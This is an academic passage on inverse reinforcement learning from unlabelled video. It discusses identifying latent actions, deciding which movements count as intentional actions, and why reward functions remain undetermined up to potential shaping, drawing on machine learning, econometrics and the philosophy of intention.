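Schur also assumes that the researcher knows how many actions there are and who appears in each clip, and that a demonstrator's identity affects the next frame only through her action. Home videos often break the last assumption. Families own different televisions, and one cook may open a jar that another, trying just as hard, cannot. The method would mistake a difference in equipment or strength for a difference in habits.

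Naming the actions is a smaller difficulty. For the television, a researcher can call the action that leads to more changes "pressing". In general, the method could number the actions differently in every frame, but Schur shows that one numbering applies throughout if the frames form a connected whole and the effects of actions vary smoothly across it. A few labelled examples then supply the real names. If the footage falls into unconnected parts, such as kitchens and cockpits, each part needs its own labelled examples.

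### One person whose habits change

Economists have studied the same mixture where they can see results but not choices. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, show that one person can take the place of several demonstrators if her habits change over time and the dynamics do not. They applied the idea to US governors between 1950 and 2000. Nobody records whether a governor makes an effort, but effort affects spending per head, which is recorded. A governor near the end of a term has less reason to try, so the pattern of spending shifts even if effort has the same effect as before. Hu and Xin estimated that governors were 31 per cent more likely to shirk in the last year of a term than in the first.

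Their method assumes that the choice shifts the average outcome and that the random variation around this average is the same whatever the choice, so it does not need a governor who always shirks. The average, spread and lopsidedness of the outcomes then differ between two periods only because the choice probabilities differ. Subtracting one period's figures from the other's removes the unknown random variation and leaves equations that they can solve for the effect of each choice, and then for how often the person made it. They identify "effort" by assuming that it leads to better outcomes.

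Hu and Xin also inferred preferences. They simulated 10,000 agents whose rewards put a weight of 0.8 on the outcome and a penalty of 0.3 on effort. In the simplest version, the estimates averaged 0.87 and 0.33 without using any recorded choices. This is encouraging, though the researchers supplied the right form for the reward function and the right discount rate, and the state was one number instead of an image. The assumption about random variation also does not suit an outcome that can only be "changed" or "unchanged". For such cases, Hu and Xin need two traces of each choice that are independent of each other given the choice. A second camera pointed at the viewer's armchair might supply the extra trace.

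### When a learned code matches an action

Latent action models have to solve the same problem without knowing who is in the video. In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Sébastien Lachapelle sets three requirements for their codes:

1. Determinism: an action taken in a given state always gets the same code.
2. Disentanglement: an action's code does not depend on the state. Otherwise code 1 might mean "left" in one place and "right" in another.
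3. Informativeness: different actions get different codes.

Codes that meet all three are the real actions under other names. For IRL they would be nearly as good as a log.

Lachapelle proves that a version of LAPO, the latent action method described earlier, meets these requirements with unlimited data. His version adds a penalty for randomness in the encoder's choice of code. The proof covers a finite list of actions, at least as many codes as actions, and dynamics that involve no chance. It also needs four conditions:

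- Continuity: for any given action, a small change in the present frame makes only a small change in the next one.
- Injectivity: two different actions in the same state never lead to the same next frame.
- Connectedness: the states in which demonstrators take a given action form a single piece, with no gaps that separate some of them from the rest.
- Overlap: for any two actions, there are states in which demonstrators sometimes take one and sometimes the other.

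Continuity and injectivity together guarantee determinism. Adding connectedness guarantees disentanglement, and adding overlap guarantees informativeness.

The television problem cannot arise under the assumption that nothing happens by chance, because that assumption rules out both faulty sets and unreliable remotes. Ordinary video does not satisfy this assumption. According to Lee and colleagues, footage from outside the laboratory typically contains exogenous change at least as large as the effect of the action.

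Continuity is the most plausible of the four conditions because most physical things move smoothly. It fails when a tiny difference determines whether, for example, a cup tips over.

Injectivity, the condition that different actions produce different outcomes, fails more often. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, examined a latent action model for a simulated robot arm that handles a cube. They sampled outcomes and searched for substantially different command sequences that would reach each one within a set tolerance. They found at least two for 95 per cent of the outcomes. A code based on the frames before and after the commands describes the outcome, so it cannot distinguish between command sequences that reach the same one.

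How much this matters depends on what the demonstrator cares about. Ki and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the present and next states, the best policy over codes matches the best policy over real actions, within the behaviour their data cover. If the reward also depends on how the demonstrator gets from one state to the next, a single code can cover actions with different rewards. For example, someone who lifts a box with her knees bent to spare her back may leave it in the same place as someone who doesn't, and a code for the box's new position would not show that she was protecting her back.

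The same experiments bear on disentanglement. Ki and colleagues took codes from one state and looked for commands that would produce the coded outcome in another. In 73 per cent of cases, they found no command that came close enough. A longer search might have found more such commands, but the result suggests that many codes have no stable meaning outside the states they came from.

Whether the footage satisfies connectedness and overlap depends on the demonstrators' habits. Connectedness fails if a woman turns her wrist clockwise both to unlock her front door and to tighten a jar lid, and no footage links the two situations by gradual steps. The same turn could then have one code at the door and another in the kitchen. Overlap fails if a driver always brakes at a red light and always accelerates at a green one. Braking and accelerating can then share a code, because the decoder can predict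 from the colour of the light alone which will follow.

When a condition fails, collecting more video of the same kind does not fix it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes a similar point about scale, and warns that accurately reconstructing the next frame is weak evidence that a code captures control. It recommends checking whether the code predicts the effects an agent can control, stays the same when the camera or background moves, and translates into real actions by a simple rule. The last check needs at least some true action labels.

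### Demonstrators who are too predictable

The driver at the traffic lights is close to a case that Lachapelle treats separately, in which the present frame fully determines the demonstrator's action. The decoder can then learn to predict the next frame with the driver's response already included. Its predictions are perfect whatever the code is, so the encoder can give every moment the same code without reducing accuracy. Nothing in the model's training indicates that the driver could have done otherwise, so it predicts that a car will stop at a red light in the same way it predicts that a dropped ball will fall.

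Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens between this extreme and complete randomness, using the linear model described earlier. They split the action into two parts:

a = Πo + s

The matrix Π gives the part of the action that follows from the present frame, o, and s is the random part. During training, the decoder can learn to account for the effect of Πo, so the code may be left with only the effect of s. This explains why the codes in Zhang and colleagues' simulations held less information about more predictable demonstrators. They concluded that expert footage may not be enough to train a latent action model, and recommended data from people who behave more randomly.

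This is awkward for IRL, which usually relies on demonstrators who are good at getting what they want. When the actions are recorded, reliability helps, which is why a single evening on the coast road in the junction example was stronger evidence with α at 3 than with α at 1. But reliability also leaves less for a code to convey, so a latent action model has least reason to encode the actions that would be most informative to an IRL algorithm. When α is 1, a driver who cares only about time takes the motorway on 73 per cent of evenings, and learning which road she took provides 0.84 bits of information on average, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. When α is 3, she takes the motorway on 95 per cent of evenings, and the figure falls to 0.28 bits.

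An inverse dynamics model trained on true labels avoids this problem because it predicts the action, not the frame. Another solution is to pool footage of experts who want different things. Each driver may be predictable to someone who knows her goals, but a frame of the junction does not show whether she likes the sea. The decoder cannot predict her turn from the frame, so the code has to carry that information. Schur's method needs the same kind of variety. Standard IRL, however, assumes that all the demonstrations come from one reward function, so a researcher who pools the footage to identify the actions must then separate it by driver to infer what each one wants.

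### Backgrounds that follow a pattern

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, used another way to measure how much is lost when actions are missing. They studied systems that learn from video to compress each frame into one of a limited number of states, then use this compression, unchanged, for reinforcement learning. Their theoretical results depend on whether the noise in the video is fresh in every frame, such as camera grain, or continues from one frame to the next, such as geese walking past in the background.

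When the noise is drawn fresh in each frame and the data meet some conditions, the amount of video needed provably grows as a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states. Learning from video can be exponentially worse than learning from footage with action labels if the noise continues over time.

In one example, a picture shows many identical mazes in a square grid. Each maze contains a player, and the agent controls only one of the players. With a record of the agent's actions, the player who responds to them is easy to find. Without one, the players all look alike, so a system that must not lose the right player has to keep track of them all. If each player can be in ten positions, the maze that matters has ten states, but a three-by-three grid has a billion and a four-by-four grid has ten million billion.

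According to the theorem, for any method of learning a compact set of states from video, there is some environment in which the resulting policy falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount. This holds however much video the method has and however much the agent practises afterwards, even though an algorithm with access to the actions could learn the same environment from a moderate amount of experience. For a shortfall of 0.01, any set of up to about 17 million states counts as compact.

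The bound is a worst case and concerns states, not action labels. Misra and colleagues say it generally applies to latent action methods too, but they expect these methods to work well where the agent's action is the best predictor of what changes, as in many 3D games.

The experiments fit the theory. Ten coloured diamonds were drawn over the picture in a simple navigation game. A system trained to predict future frames still learned to play well when the diamonds jumped at random, but did much worse when they moved along steady paths. Another system, trained to judge whether two frames came from the same episode, failed completely, perhaps because it could make that judgment from the diamonds alone. A system trained with action labels continued to do well.

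Comparing demonstrators also helps here, and the comparison can be much less demanding than Schur's. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) considers video of two agents with different habits in the same environment. The things an agent controls will behave differently in the two sets of footage, while the background will behave the same. In the grid of mazes, the player being controlled is the one who moves differently when someone else takes over the controls.

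Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of video needed then depends on the states the agents can control and does not depend directly on how complicated the background is. In every such state, the relative chances of any two possible next states must differ between the agents by at least some fixed factor. Ann and Cat would easily meet a condition of this kind, since the odds of a channel change are one to nine for Ann and even for Cat. Their footage is enough to show that viewers affect the channel, but not how often either of them presses the remote.

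The proof also requires that the agents ignore the background when choosing actions. Misra and colleagues make the same assumption, arguing that a player is unlikely to turn left because some leaves are moving. That is reasonable for leaves, but people respond all the time to things they don't control. A driver doesn't control a child who runs into the road, but she brakes because of him. A system that kept only what the driver controls would remove the child from the scene, and her braking would look like a preference for stopping there.

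## Which movements count as actions

Even if a researcher had an exact record of how every joint in the demonstrator's body moved, rather than a video, he would still have to decide which movements were actions and what to call them.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone else has poisoned the water, so the man pumping is also poisoning the people inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds that he may be doing his job, clicking out a steady rhythm and making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. One movement of his arm fits all these descriptions, but he may intend only some of them. Anscombe's test is to ask him, "Why are you doing that?" If he replies that he hadn't noticed the shadow, he isn't making it intentionally.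 If he replies that he wants to fill the tank, or even that he has no particular reason, he is pumping intentionally.

The reward that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers depends on how the action is described. An algorithm would infer that the man wants the people dead if the label is "poisons the household", but that he wants the house to have water, or wants his wages, if the label is "pumps water".

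A cautious researcher could avoid choosing by recording only that the man moved the handle. Candidate reward functions could then give points for water, rhythm, shadows or deaths, and more footage would help to tell them apart. For example, a man who wants shadows would stop when the sun goes in, while one who wants water would stop when the tank is full. This works fairly well for the pump if the researcher also knows whether the man has heard about the poison. But it assumes that he chose to move his arm. Each factor in Bayes' rule is the probability of a choice, so a movement that nobody chose should not be included.

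Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod imagined a harder case in 2005. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who removes appendixes from anaesthetised patients. As Mr Hyde, the same man makes the same cuts in victims who are paralysed but awake, because he enjoys their pain. In *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, Jacob (2008) distinguishes two kinds of intention. A motor intention guides the movement itself, such as grasping the scalpel and applying it to the skin, and Jekyll and Hyde share it. A social intention is an intention to affect someone else, such as Jekyll's intention to heal his patients or Hyde's to hurt his victims. The same motor intention can serve many social intentions.

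Logs of Jekyll's and Hyde's hand movements would be identical, and a film would show a motionless body on the table in both cases. If a researcher labels both incisions "performs surgery", an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm will infer that Hyde wants to cure people, whereas labelling both "cuts a person open" may lead it to infer that Jekyll likes cutting people open.

### Reflexes and accidents

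Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If a researcher labels the blow as an action, the algorithm compares it with everything else the pilot might have done, such as shielding his face or shouting for help, and infers that he prefers to hit people who attack him. If the researcher labels it as a reflex, the algorithm treats it as part of the dynamics, something that happens to his body when he is struck, and infers nothing from it about what he wants.

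An algorithm that counts reflexes as choices can be right by luck. It would correctly conclude from blinking that people value their eyes, but it would also conclude from the knee-jerk reflex that patients like to kick their doctors. Leaving out all automatic movements would discard some evidence, because some of them result from earlier choices. If the pilot hits back without thinking because he has boxed for ten years, the blow is some evidence that he likes boxing, though perhaps not that he wanted to hurt his attacker.

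Accidents usually happen while someone is trying to do something else. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, gives the example of someone who may throw a baseball intentionally without intentionally breaking a window. If a researcher labels the clip "breaks a window", an algorithm would infer that the thrower likes breaking windows. If the label is "throws a ball" and the breakage is treated as bad luck, the algorithm would infer that the thrower likes baseball and will accept some risk to the neighbours' windows. If the researcher discards the clip as an accident, the algorithm also loses the evidence that the thrower likes baseball.

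The Boltzmann-rational model allows for errors, but it treats them as bad choices and assigns lower probabilities to worse ones. Accidents don't follow this rule. A ladder is no less likely to wobble when a fall would be fatal. An algorithm that treats a man's fatal fall as a Boltzmann error will calculate that the fall was extremely unlikely if he valued his life, and so will lower its estimate of how much he valued it.

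### Doing nothing

Declining to act can be as informative as acting. Suppose a woman keeps reading while somebody knocks at the door. If the researcher labels this "ignores the knock", an algorithm would infer that she would rather not have company. If the researcher records no action, the algorithm infers nothing, which is correct if she can't hear the knock because she is wearing headphones hidden under her hair. Latent action models are poorly suited to distinguishing these cases because they encode changes between frames, and here hardly anything changes. The model in *Watch and Learn* has a label for waiting, but it would presumably give the same label to a computer user who has decided to wait and to one who has gone to make coffee.

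A researcher who counts inaction as a choice has to decide which options the person declined. A woman who spends an evening at home might not phone her mother or study Portuguese that evening. If the researcher treats everything she didn't do as an option she considered, the algorithm will assign a low reward to studying Portuguese, even though the idea may never have occurred to her.

He also has to decide how many times she declined to answer the door. At ten frames a second, a minute of ignoring it could count as one decision or 600. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of separate decisions, so if the algorithm treats each frame as a new decision of the same kind, it will assign a very high probability to her disliking visitors after a single minute.

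### Wrists, jars and dinners

A cook turns her wrist, which opens a jar, which is part of making dinner. The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares actions like these to matryoshka dolls, nested one inside another. It can be hard to say when the larger actions happen. Anscombe gave the example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. If poisoning the household is one of his actions, she asked, when does he do it? It could be while he pumps, when the people drink or when they die. Anyone labelling a video has to settle such questions, at least roughly, to mark where an action starts and ends.

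At the scale of the wrist, the cook's options are to turn it one way, turn it the other way or keep it still, and an algorithm that didn't look ahead would infer that she likes turning her wrist. At the scale of the jar, it would infer that she wants what is inside, and at the scale of dinner, that she prefers cooking to ordering a takeaway.

The Boltzmann-rational model gives different results at different scales of action. In principle the scale shouldn't matter, because Q\* includes everything that follows from an action, so the value of a turn of the wrist includes the value of the dinner it helps to make. Suppose the cook makes dinner on seven evenings out of eight and orders a takeaway on the other. With α at 1, an algorithm working at the scale of dinners infers that cooking is worth ln 7, or 1.95 points, more to her than a takeaway. Suppose she also makes three movements a second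 while cooking, and only one in a hundred is pointless. An algorithm working at the scale of movements infers that a useful movement is worth ln 99, or 4.6 points, more to her than a pointless one. But a pointless movement only delays her by a third of a second. Together, the two results imply that this delay bothers her more than twice as much as having a takeaway instead of a home-cooked dinner.

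The researcher can fix this by assuming that people are much more reliable in small movements than in large decisions, and using a higher α for movements. He then needs to find the right α for every scale.

### What a ready-made classifier assumes

An action classifier is software that labels each stretch of video with an action from a list. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a researcher who uses an off-the-shelf classifier for IRL also adopts contentious assumptions about the mind. Whether the pilot's blow reveals anything about his values may depend on what went on in his mind before he struck. When the classifier's developers put "hitting" on the list, they decided that question, perhaps unknowingly, for every blow it labels.

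IRL can't later correct the decision about which movements count as actions, they argue, because its data don't include the mental process that connects what someone wants with what their body does. The pilot in the film may have chosen to strike, or his arm may have moved by reflex. If both explanations predict the same frames, more footage won't show which is correct.

Philosophers don't agree on the answer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a deep opposition between those who think an intention is a mental state that explains what someone does and those who don't. Anscombe would have begun by asking the pilot why he hit the man, not by looking for an event in his head. She counts an answer like "He attacked me first" as a mark of intentional action, but not "I just saw my arm move." But people can also think up reasons afterwards for things they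 did automatically, so someone who asked her question and someone who used a brain scan could reach different conclusions about the same blow.

### Reading intention from a reach

Steinhardt and Evans's argument is strongest if the two accounts predict the same frames, but they may not. A reflex usually starts sooner than a deliberate blow, and Hyde may hold his scalpel differently from Jekyll. In *Intentions in the brain*, Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) predict that an observer could tell the two men apart by how they reach for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre. Their evidence comes from people handling ordinary objects. For example, people who grasp a bottle to pour from it extend their middle and ring fingers further than people who are about to throw it, move it or pass it to someone.

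In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) measured how much information about intention a reach contains and how much of it observers can use. They asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, either to pour or to drink, and recorded 16 features of each movement, such as wrist height. A linear formula using these features identified the right intention 92.3 per cent of the time.

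Human observers did much worse. They watched clips that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle. With 100 clips chosen as typical of the two intentions, they scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a fuller set of 256 clips, the score fell to 0.53, which was not reliably better than guessing. When Cavallo and colleagues picked the 100 clips they expected to be easiest, observers got 68 per cent right.

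The results are weaker still in other experiments. Naish, Reader and colleagues (2013), in *To eat or not to eat?*, found early differences between reaching for an object to eat it and reaching for it to put it somewhere else, but observers couldn't tell the two apart until the hand had finished grasping the object. Ansuini and colleagues object that the clips were not chosen for their movements, so the movements observers saw may not have differed enough to tell apart.

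In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) filmed actors from across a table, as a fellow diner would see them, reaching for a cup either to drink from it or to move it. The actors wore hats that hid their eyes. Observers judged which action the actor intended, and guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. The median score was 50.8 per cent in the first experiment, with 30 observers, and the average was 46.9 per cent in a preregistered second experiment, with 50. The researchers hadn't measured the actors' movements, so they couldn't tell whether the information was missing or the observers had failed to use it.

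A more recent experiment gave a small positive result. In *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025) asked 40 people to judge from a reach whether someone was about to put a wooden block down or pass it to a partner. The average score was 0.54 on the scale that Cavallo and colleagues used. Twenty observers did fairly well, 13 were close to guessing and seven tended to get it backwards. A second group, who could also see the person's face, did no better on average. The 0.54 may partly reflect the partner's presence rather than intention, because only the people passing the block had a partner in front of them, and having one there tended to slow people down whatever they were about to do.

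So movement carries some evidence of intention, and software may be able to use more of it than people can. But these experiments involved only two possible intentions, and the question was what the person would do in the next second or two. Filming a woman with a bottle for longer will show whether she meant to drink. Hyde's reason for operating, however, may never show in any later movement, and IRL is mostly concerned with reasons of that kind.

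The experiments also suggest a way round part of Steinhardt and Evans's argument. Cavallo and colleagues could fit their formula because they had told each person what to do with the bottle, so they knew the intention in advance. Researchers could study blows in the same way, by startling some people, asking others to strike deliberately and training software to tell the difference. An IRL algorithm could then use that software to make a distinction it could not have learned from ordinary footage. The researchers would still have to decide how to classify the boxer's movements.

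Context is often a better guide than movement to what someone is doing. In an example quoted by Ansuini and colleagues, a man who suddenly waves his arm in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and an approaching taxi makes hailing more likely. But this inference relies on knowing what people in the street usually want. A classifier that uses context therefore builds an assumption about what people want into the label, and the IRL algorithm then infers what they want from that label. This does little harm when the person wants what most people want, but if Hyde works in an operating theatre, the classifier will mistake him for a surgeon.

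### How annotators label actions

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the labels often come from people who watched the footage but never met the person in it. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) point out that most such datasets record what people do rather than what they are trying to do, and mostly show people succeeding. To provide some failures, they collected 20,338 clips, totalling more than 50 hours, from YouTube compilations of mishaps. In one clip, a person tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea.

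Paid online workers marked when failure began, which the instructions equated with when actions started to become unintentional. Three workers marked each clip, and their answers typically differed by about half a second. This agreement is impressive, but Epstein and colleagues had already removed the clips where most workers saw no failure. Failing is also not quite the same as acting unintentionally. Another clip shows two children in a competitive game that one of them must lose, and the loser may well have intended every move.

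Epstein and colleagues also note that the speed of a video strongly affects whether people think an action is intentional. Someone who sits down slowly seems to do it on purpose, while someone who drops suddenly into a seat seems to have fallen. Changing the playback speed can therefore change an annotator's judgment of intention, even though the person in the video did the same thing.

*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) gave each clip in the labelled part of this collection one label for the goal-directed action and another for the unintentional one. It made the labels with software that picks out a verb and its noun from a sentence and joins them. Whoever writes the sentence therefore settles Anscombe's question. If they write "a man pumps water", the label records pumping water as his action.

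Labelling is easier when the annotators already know what the person was trying to do. In *EgoOops* (2024), people follow written instructions while a camera records their point of view. Annotators label segments as either steps in the instructions or mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object, and sort the mistakes into six types. One annotator labelled everything and a second relabelled several videos. Their agreement on the mistakes was 86.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Much of this agreement comes from the instructions, which give annotators a goal to compare the person's behaviour with. People rarely follow written instructions when they cook, drive or argue with their families, so annotators of everyday video usually don't have a stated goal to refer to.

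### Testing software on intention

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers questions about them. Such models can describe a person's likely purpose in ordinary words, so these descriptions could in principle replace a classifier's fixed list of actions.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents EscherVerse, the largest of the recent tests. It has 8,000 questions about real videos, in six categories, one of which covers people's actions and intentions. The best of 27 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, answered 57.26 per cent correctly across all six categories, while 11 human annotators averaged 90.62 per cent. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

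Failure to see what was in the videos was not the main problem. Gu and colleagues wrote a simpler version of 200 of the questions, each about something a model would have to see to answer the original. Six of the seven models tested this way got 70.5 to 86.0 per cent of the simpler questions right, at least 32 percentage points more than on the originals. Questions about intention did not seem especially difficult either. In 50 pairs of questions about the same videos, many of which paired a question about someone's goal with one that didn't depend on it, the models showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two sides.

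*How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (Wen, Mainali and Sen, 2025) reports a smaller test that shows the mistakes in more detail. Four models answered open-ended questions about 30 still images. They often struggled with scenes of bullying or cheating, where a person's real purpose may differ from the apparent one. The smaller models sometimes identified the right intention from the wrong visual details, and an IRL algorithm that received only the answer could not detect this.

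Accidents are a particular worry because they are rare in the data that models learn from. *Black Swan* (2024) uses videos of unexpected events for this reason, and one of its tasks requires a model to explain an event it hasn't seen. In 2019, Epstein and colleagues measured more directly how well models recognise accidents. Their best model sorted clips into intentional, unintentional and in between with 64 per cent accuracy, against 33 per cent for guessing. A current model would very likely do better.

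Even a higher score would not show what the model had learned to match. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes the four kinds of question in IntentQA, another video test: what intention explains an action, how an intention led to an outcome, what the person will do next, and what they intended earlier. A researcher can check answers to the third kind by watching the rest of the video, but someone has to supply the right answers to the others. In EscherVerse, the right answer generally came from other annotators, so the human score of 90.62 per cent measures how often people who watched a video agreed about it. Gu and colleagues add that their test does not concern private mental states. If the 11 annotators had watched Hyde operate, they would presumably all have agreed that he was trying to help the patient.

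## Why known actions still fit many reward functions

Suppose the researcher has correctly labelled every action the demonstrator took, knows the dynamics, and has unlimited data. He can then find her policy by counting how often she takes each action in each state, because these frequencies approach her action probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that knowing the policy and the dynamics is not enough to determine the reward function, even when the demonstrator behaves exactly as the behavioural model assumes.

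### What a perfect demonstrator reveals

The simplest demonstrator to analyse is one who always takes the best available action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell studied this case and called its main difficulty degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The extreme example is a constant reward, such as zero in every state. Nothing the demonstrator does then affects her total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one she followed.

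Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much, because a researcher can construct a reward function to fit any policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this with a reward function that gives zero for every action the policy sometimes takes and a penalty for every action it never takes. This treats whatever the demonstrator does as what she wants. If she always does the same thing in a given state, her policy is the only optimal one under this reward function.

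Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which option is best either. For example, doubling every reward doubles the value of every option. A perfect demonstrator always chooses the best option, so her behaviour can't show how strongly she wants anything.

Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a perfect demonstrator, for the case where the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition in a few lines:

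Σ T(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Here a\* is the action she takes in state s, V(s′) is the total discounted reward she can expect from the next state onwards, and each sum runs over the possible next states. The reward for the present state does not appear because she gets it whatever she does. The condition only requires that the next state be at least as valuable, on average, after her action as after any other.

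Suppose a woman can be in the hall or the kitchen of a house. At each step she either stays where she is or walks to the other room, and her discount rate is 0.9. She always walks from the hall to the kitchen and then stays there. The inequalities then reduce to one condition, that the reward for being in the kitchen is at least as high as the reward for being in the hall. The kitchen and hall rewards could be 1 and 0, 1,000 and 999, or −3 and −50.

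Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the hall 0. It would give the same answer for someone who loves the kitchen and someone who barely prefers it to the hall.

### Rewards that cancel along the way

A reward function can also change in a way that affects different moves differently and still leaves the best behaviour alone. *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

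r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose she passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The change in her total discounted reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of paths does not change.

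Suppose the woman in the house gets a reward of 1 for each step she stays in the kitchen and nothing for anything else. Giving the kitchen a potential of 10 and the hall a potential of 0 produces a second reward function. Raising the hall's potential to 9 produces a third.

| Move | Likes being in the kitchen | Likes arriving | Dislikes breaking her routine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
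| Walk to the kitchen | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk back to the hall | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If she walks to the kitchen and stays for good, the first reward function gives her 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9. The second gives her 9 at once and nothing afterwards. If she walks in, stays for one step and then goes back to the hall for good, the first gives her 0.9. The second gives her 9 for arriving and takes away 8.1 for leaving two steps later, which also comes to 0.9. The third function's totals are all 9 lower when she starts in the hall, so her options rank in the same order.

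Potential shaping comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada published in 1999. It lets engineers give a learning system hints, such as extra points for getting closer to a goal, without changing which behaviour is best. The paper proves that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to the reward function that is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help design the potential, and the best behaviour stays the same even if the model's potential is badly wrong. But the same guarantee means that researchers cannot infer a large part of the reward function from behaviour.

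Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. Giving every room a potential of −10 adds 1 to every entry in the table. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, points out that a constant is harmless only when the demonstrator can't affect how long the episode lasts. If walking out of the front door ended the episode, an extra point per step would give the demonstrator a reason to stay indoors. For the same reason, a state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero.

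### Why noisy choices reveal more

So far the woman has never made a mistake. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1. Under the first reward function, walking from the hall to the kitchen is worth 9 and waiting one more step in the hall is worth 8.1, so she walks 71 per cent of the time. In the kitchen, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 8.1, so she stays 87 per cent of the time.

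A researcher who knows α can run this calculation backwards. The log of 71/29 is 0.9 and the log of 87/13 is 1.9, so he learns how much better each choice is than its alternative. This works because how often the demonstrator makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. A perfect demonstrator would walk to the kitchen every time, whether the advantage was 0.9 or 900, so the researcher could not learn its size.

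However, the extra information depends on the assumed form of the noise. If the woman stays in the hall 29 per cent of the time because the telephone rings, the figure of 0.9 does not measure how much she likes the kitchen. The researcher also has to know α, because a woman with half the rewards and twice the α would make the same choices equally often.

Even with α known, the frequencies can't distinguish between the three reward functions in the table, because all three give differences of 0.9 in the hall and 1.9 in the kitchen.

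Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the causal entropy model, the relative of the Boltzmann-rational model mentioned earlier. The demonstrator again takes better actions more often, but when she values a future state she allows for the fact that her later choices will be random too. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s on this reckoning, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there. Then

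π(a | s) = exp(α[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, given s and a. Taking the log of the first equation and substituting the second gives

r(s, a) = (1/α) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The researcher knows everything on the right-hand side except V. According to the theorem, whatever values he chooses for V, the formula gives exactly one reward function, and a demonstrator with that reward function would have those values and follow the observed policy.

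Let g(s) be the demonstrator's value in state s under the resulting reward function, minus the researcher's number for that state. By the equations, this gap always lies between γ times the smallest gap and γ times the largest. The smallest gap is therefore at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative, and the largest is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The gap must then be zero in every state.

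Two different choices of V give reward functions that differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is the first choice minus the second. This difference is potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. So if the dynamics, the discount rate and α are known, the policy determines the reward for each state and action only up to potential shaping.

With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n numbers free, one potential for each state. In the house, there are four rewards, but the policy provides only two numbers. A perfect demonstrator would provide only two inequalities.

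### The same theorem in economics

In economics, Rust showed in 1994 that a broad class of changes to people's rewards makes no difference to their choices in dynamic discrete choice models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then derived exactly how much about the rewards choice data leave undetermined. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for reinforcement learning in 2021.

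*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains why the two results agree. Economists attribute apparent mistakes to influences the researcher can't see, such as the driver's headache. If these influences add random amounts to her rewards that follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the economists' model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the causal entropy model. No record of states and actions, however long, can then show whether a driver who took the worse road was choosing partly at random or had a reason the researcher couldn't see.

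*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to the reward and the noise. If a driver has a headache, an economist who wants to measure her welfare would include the headache's effect on what the driver wanted that evening, whereas a roboticist who treats the choice as noise would leave it out.

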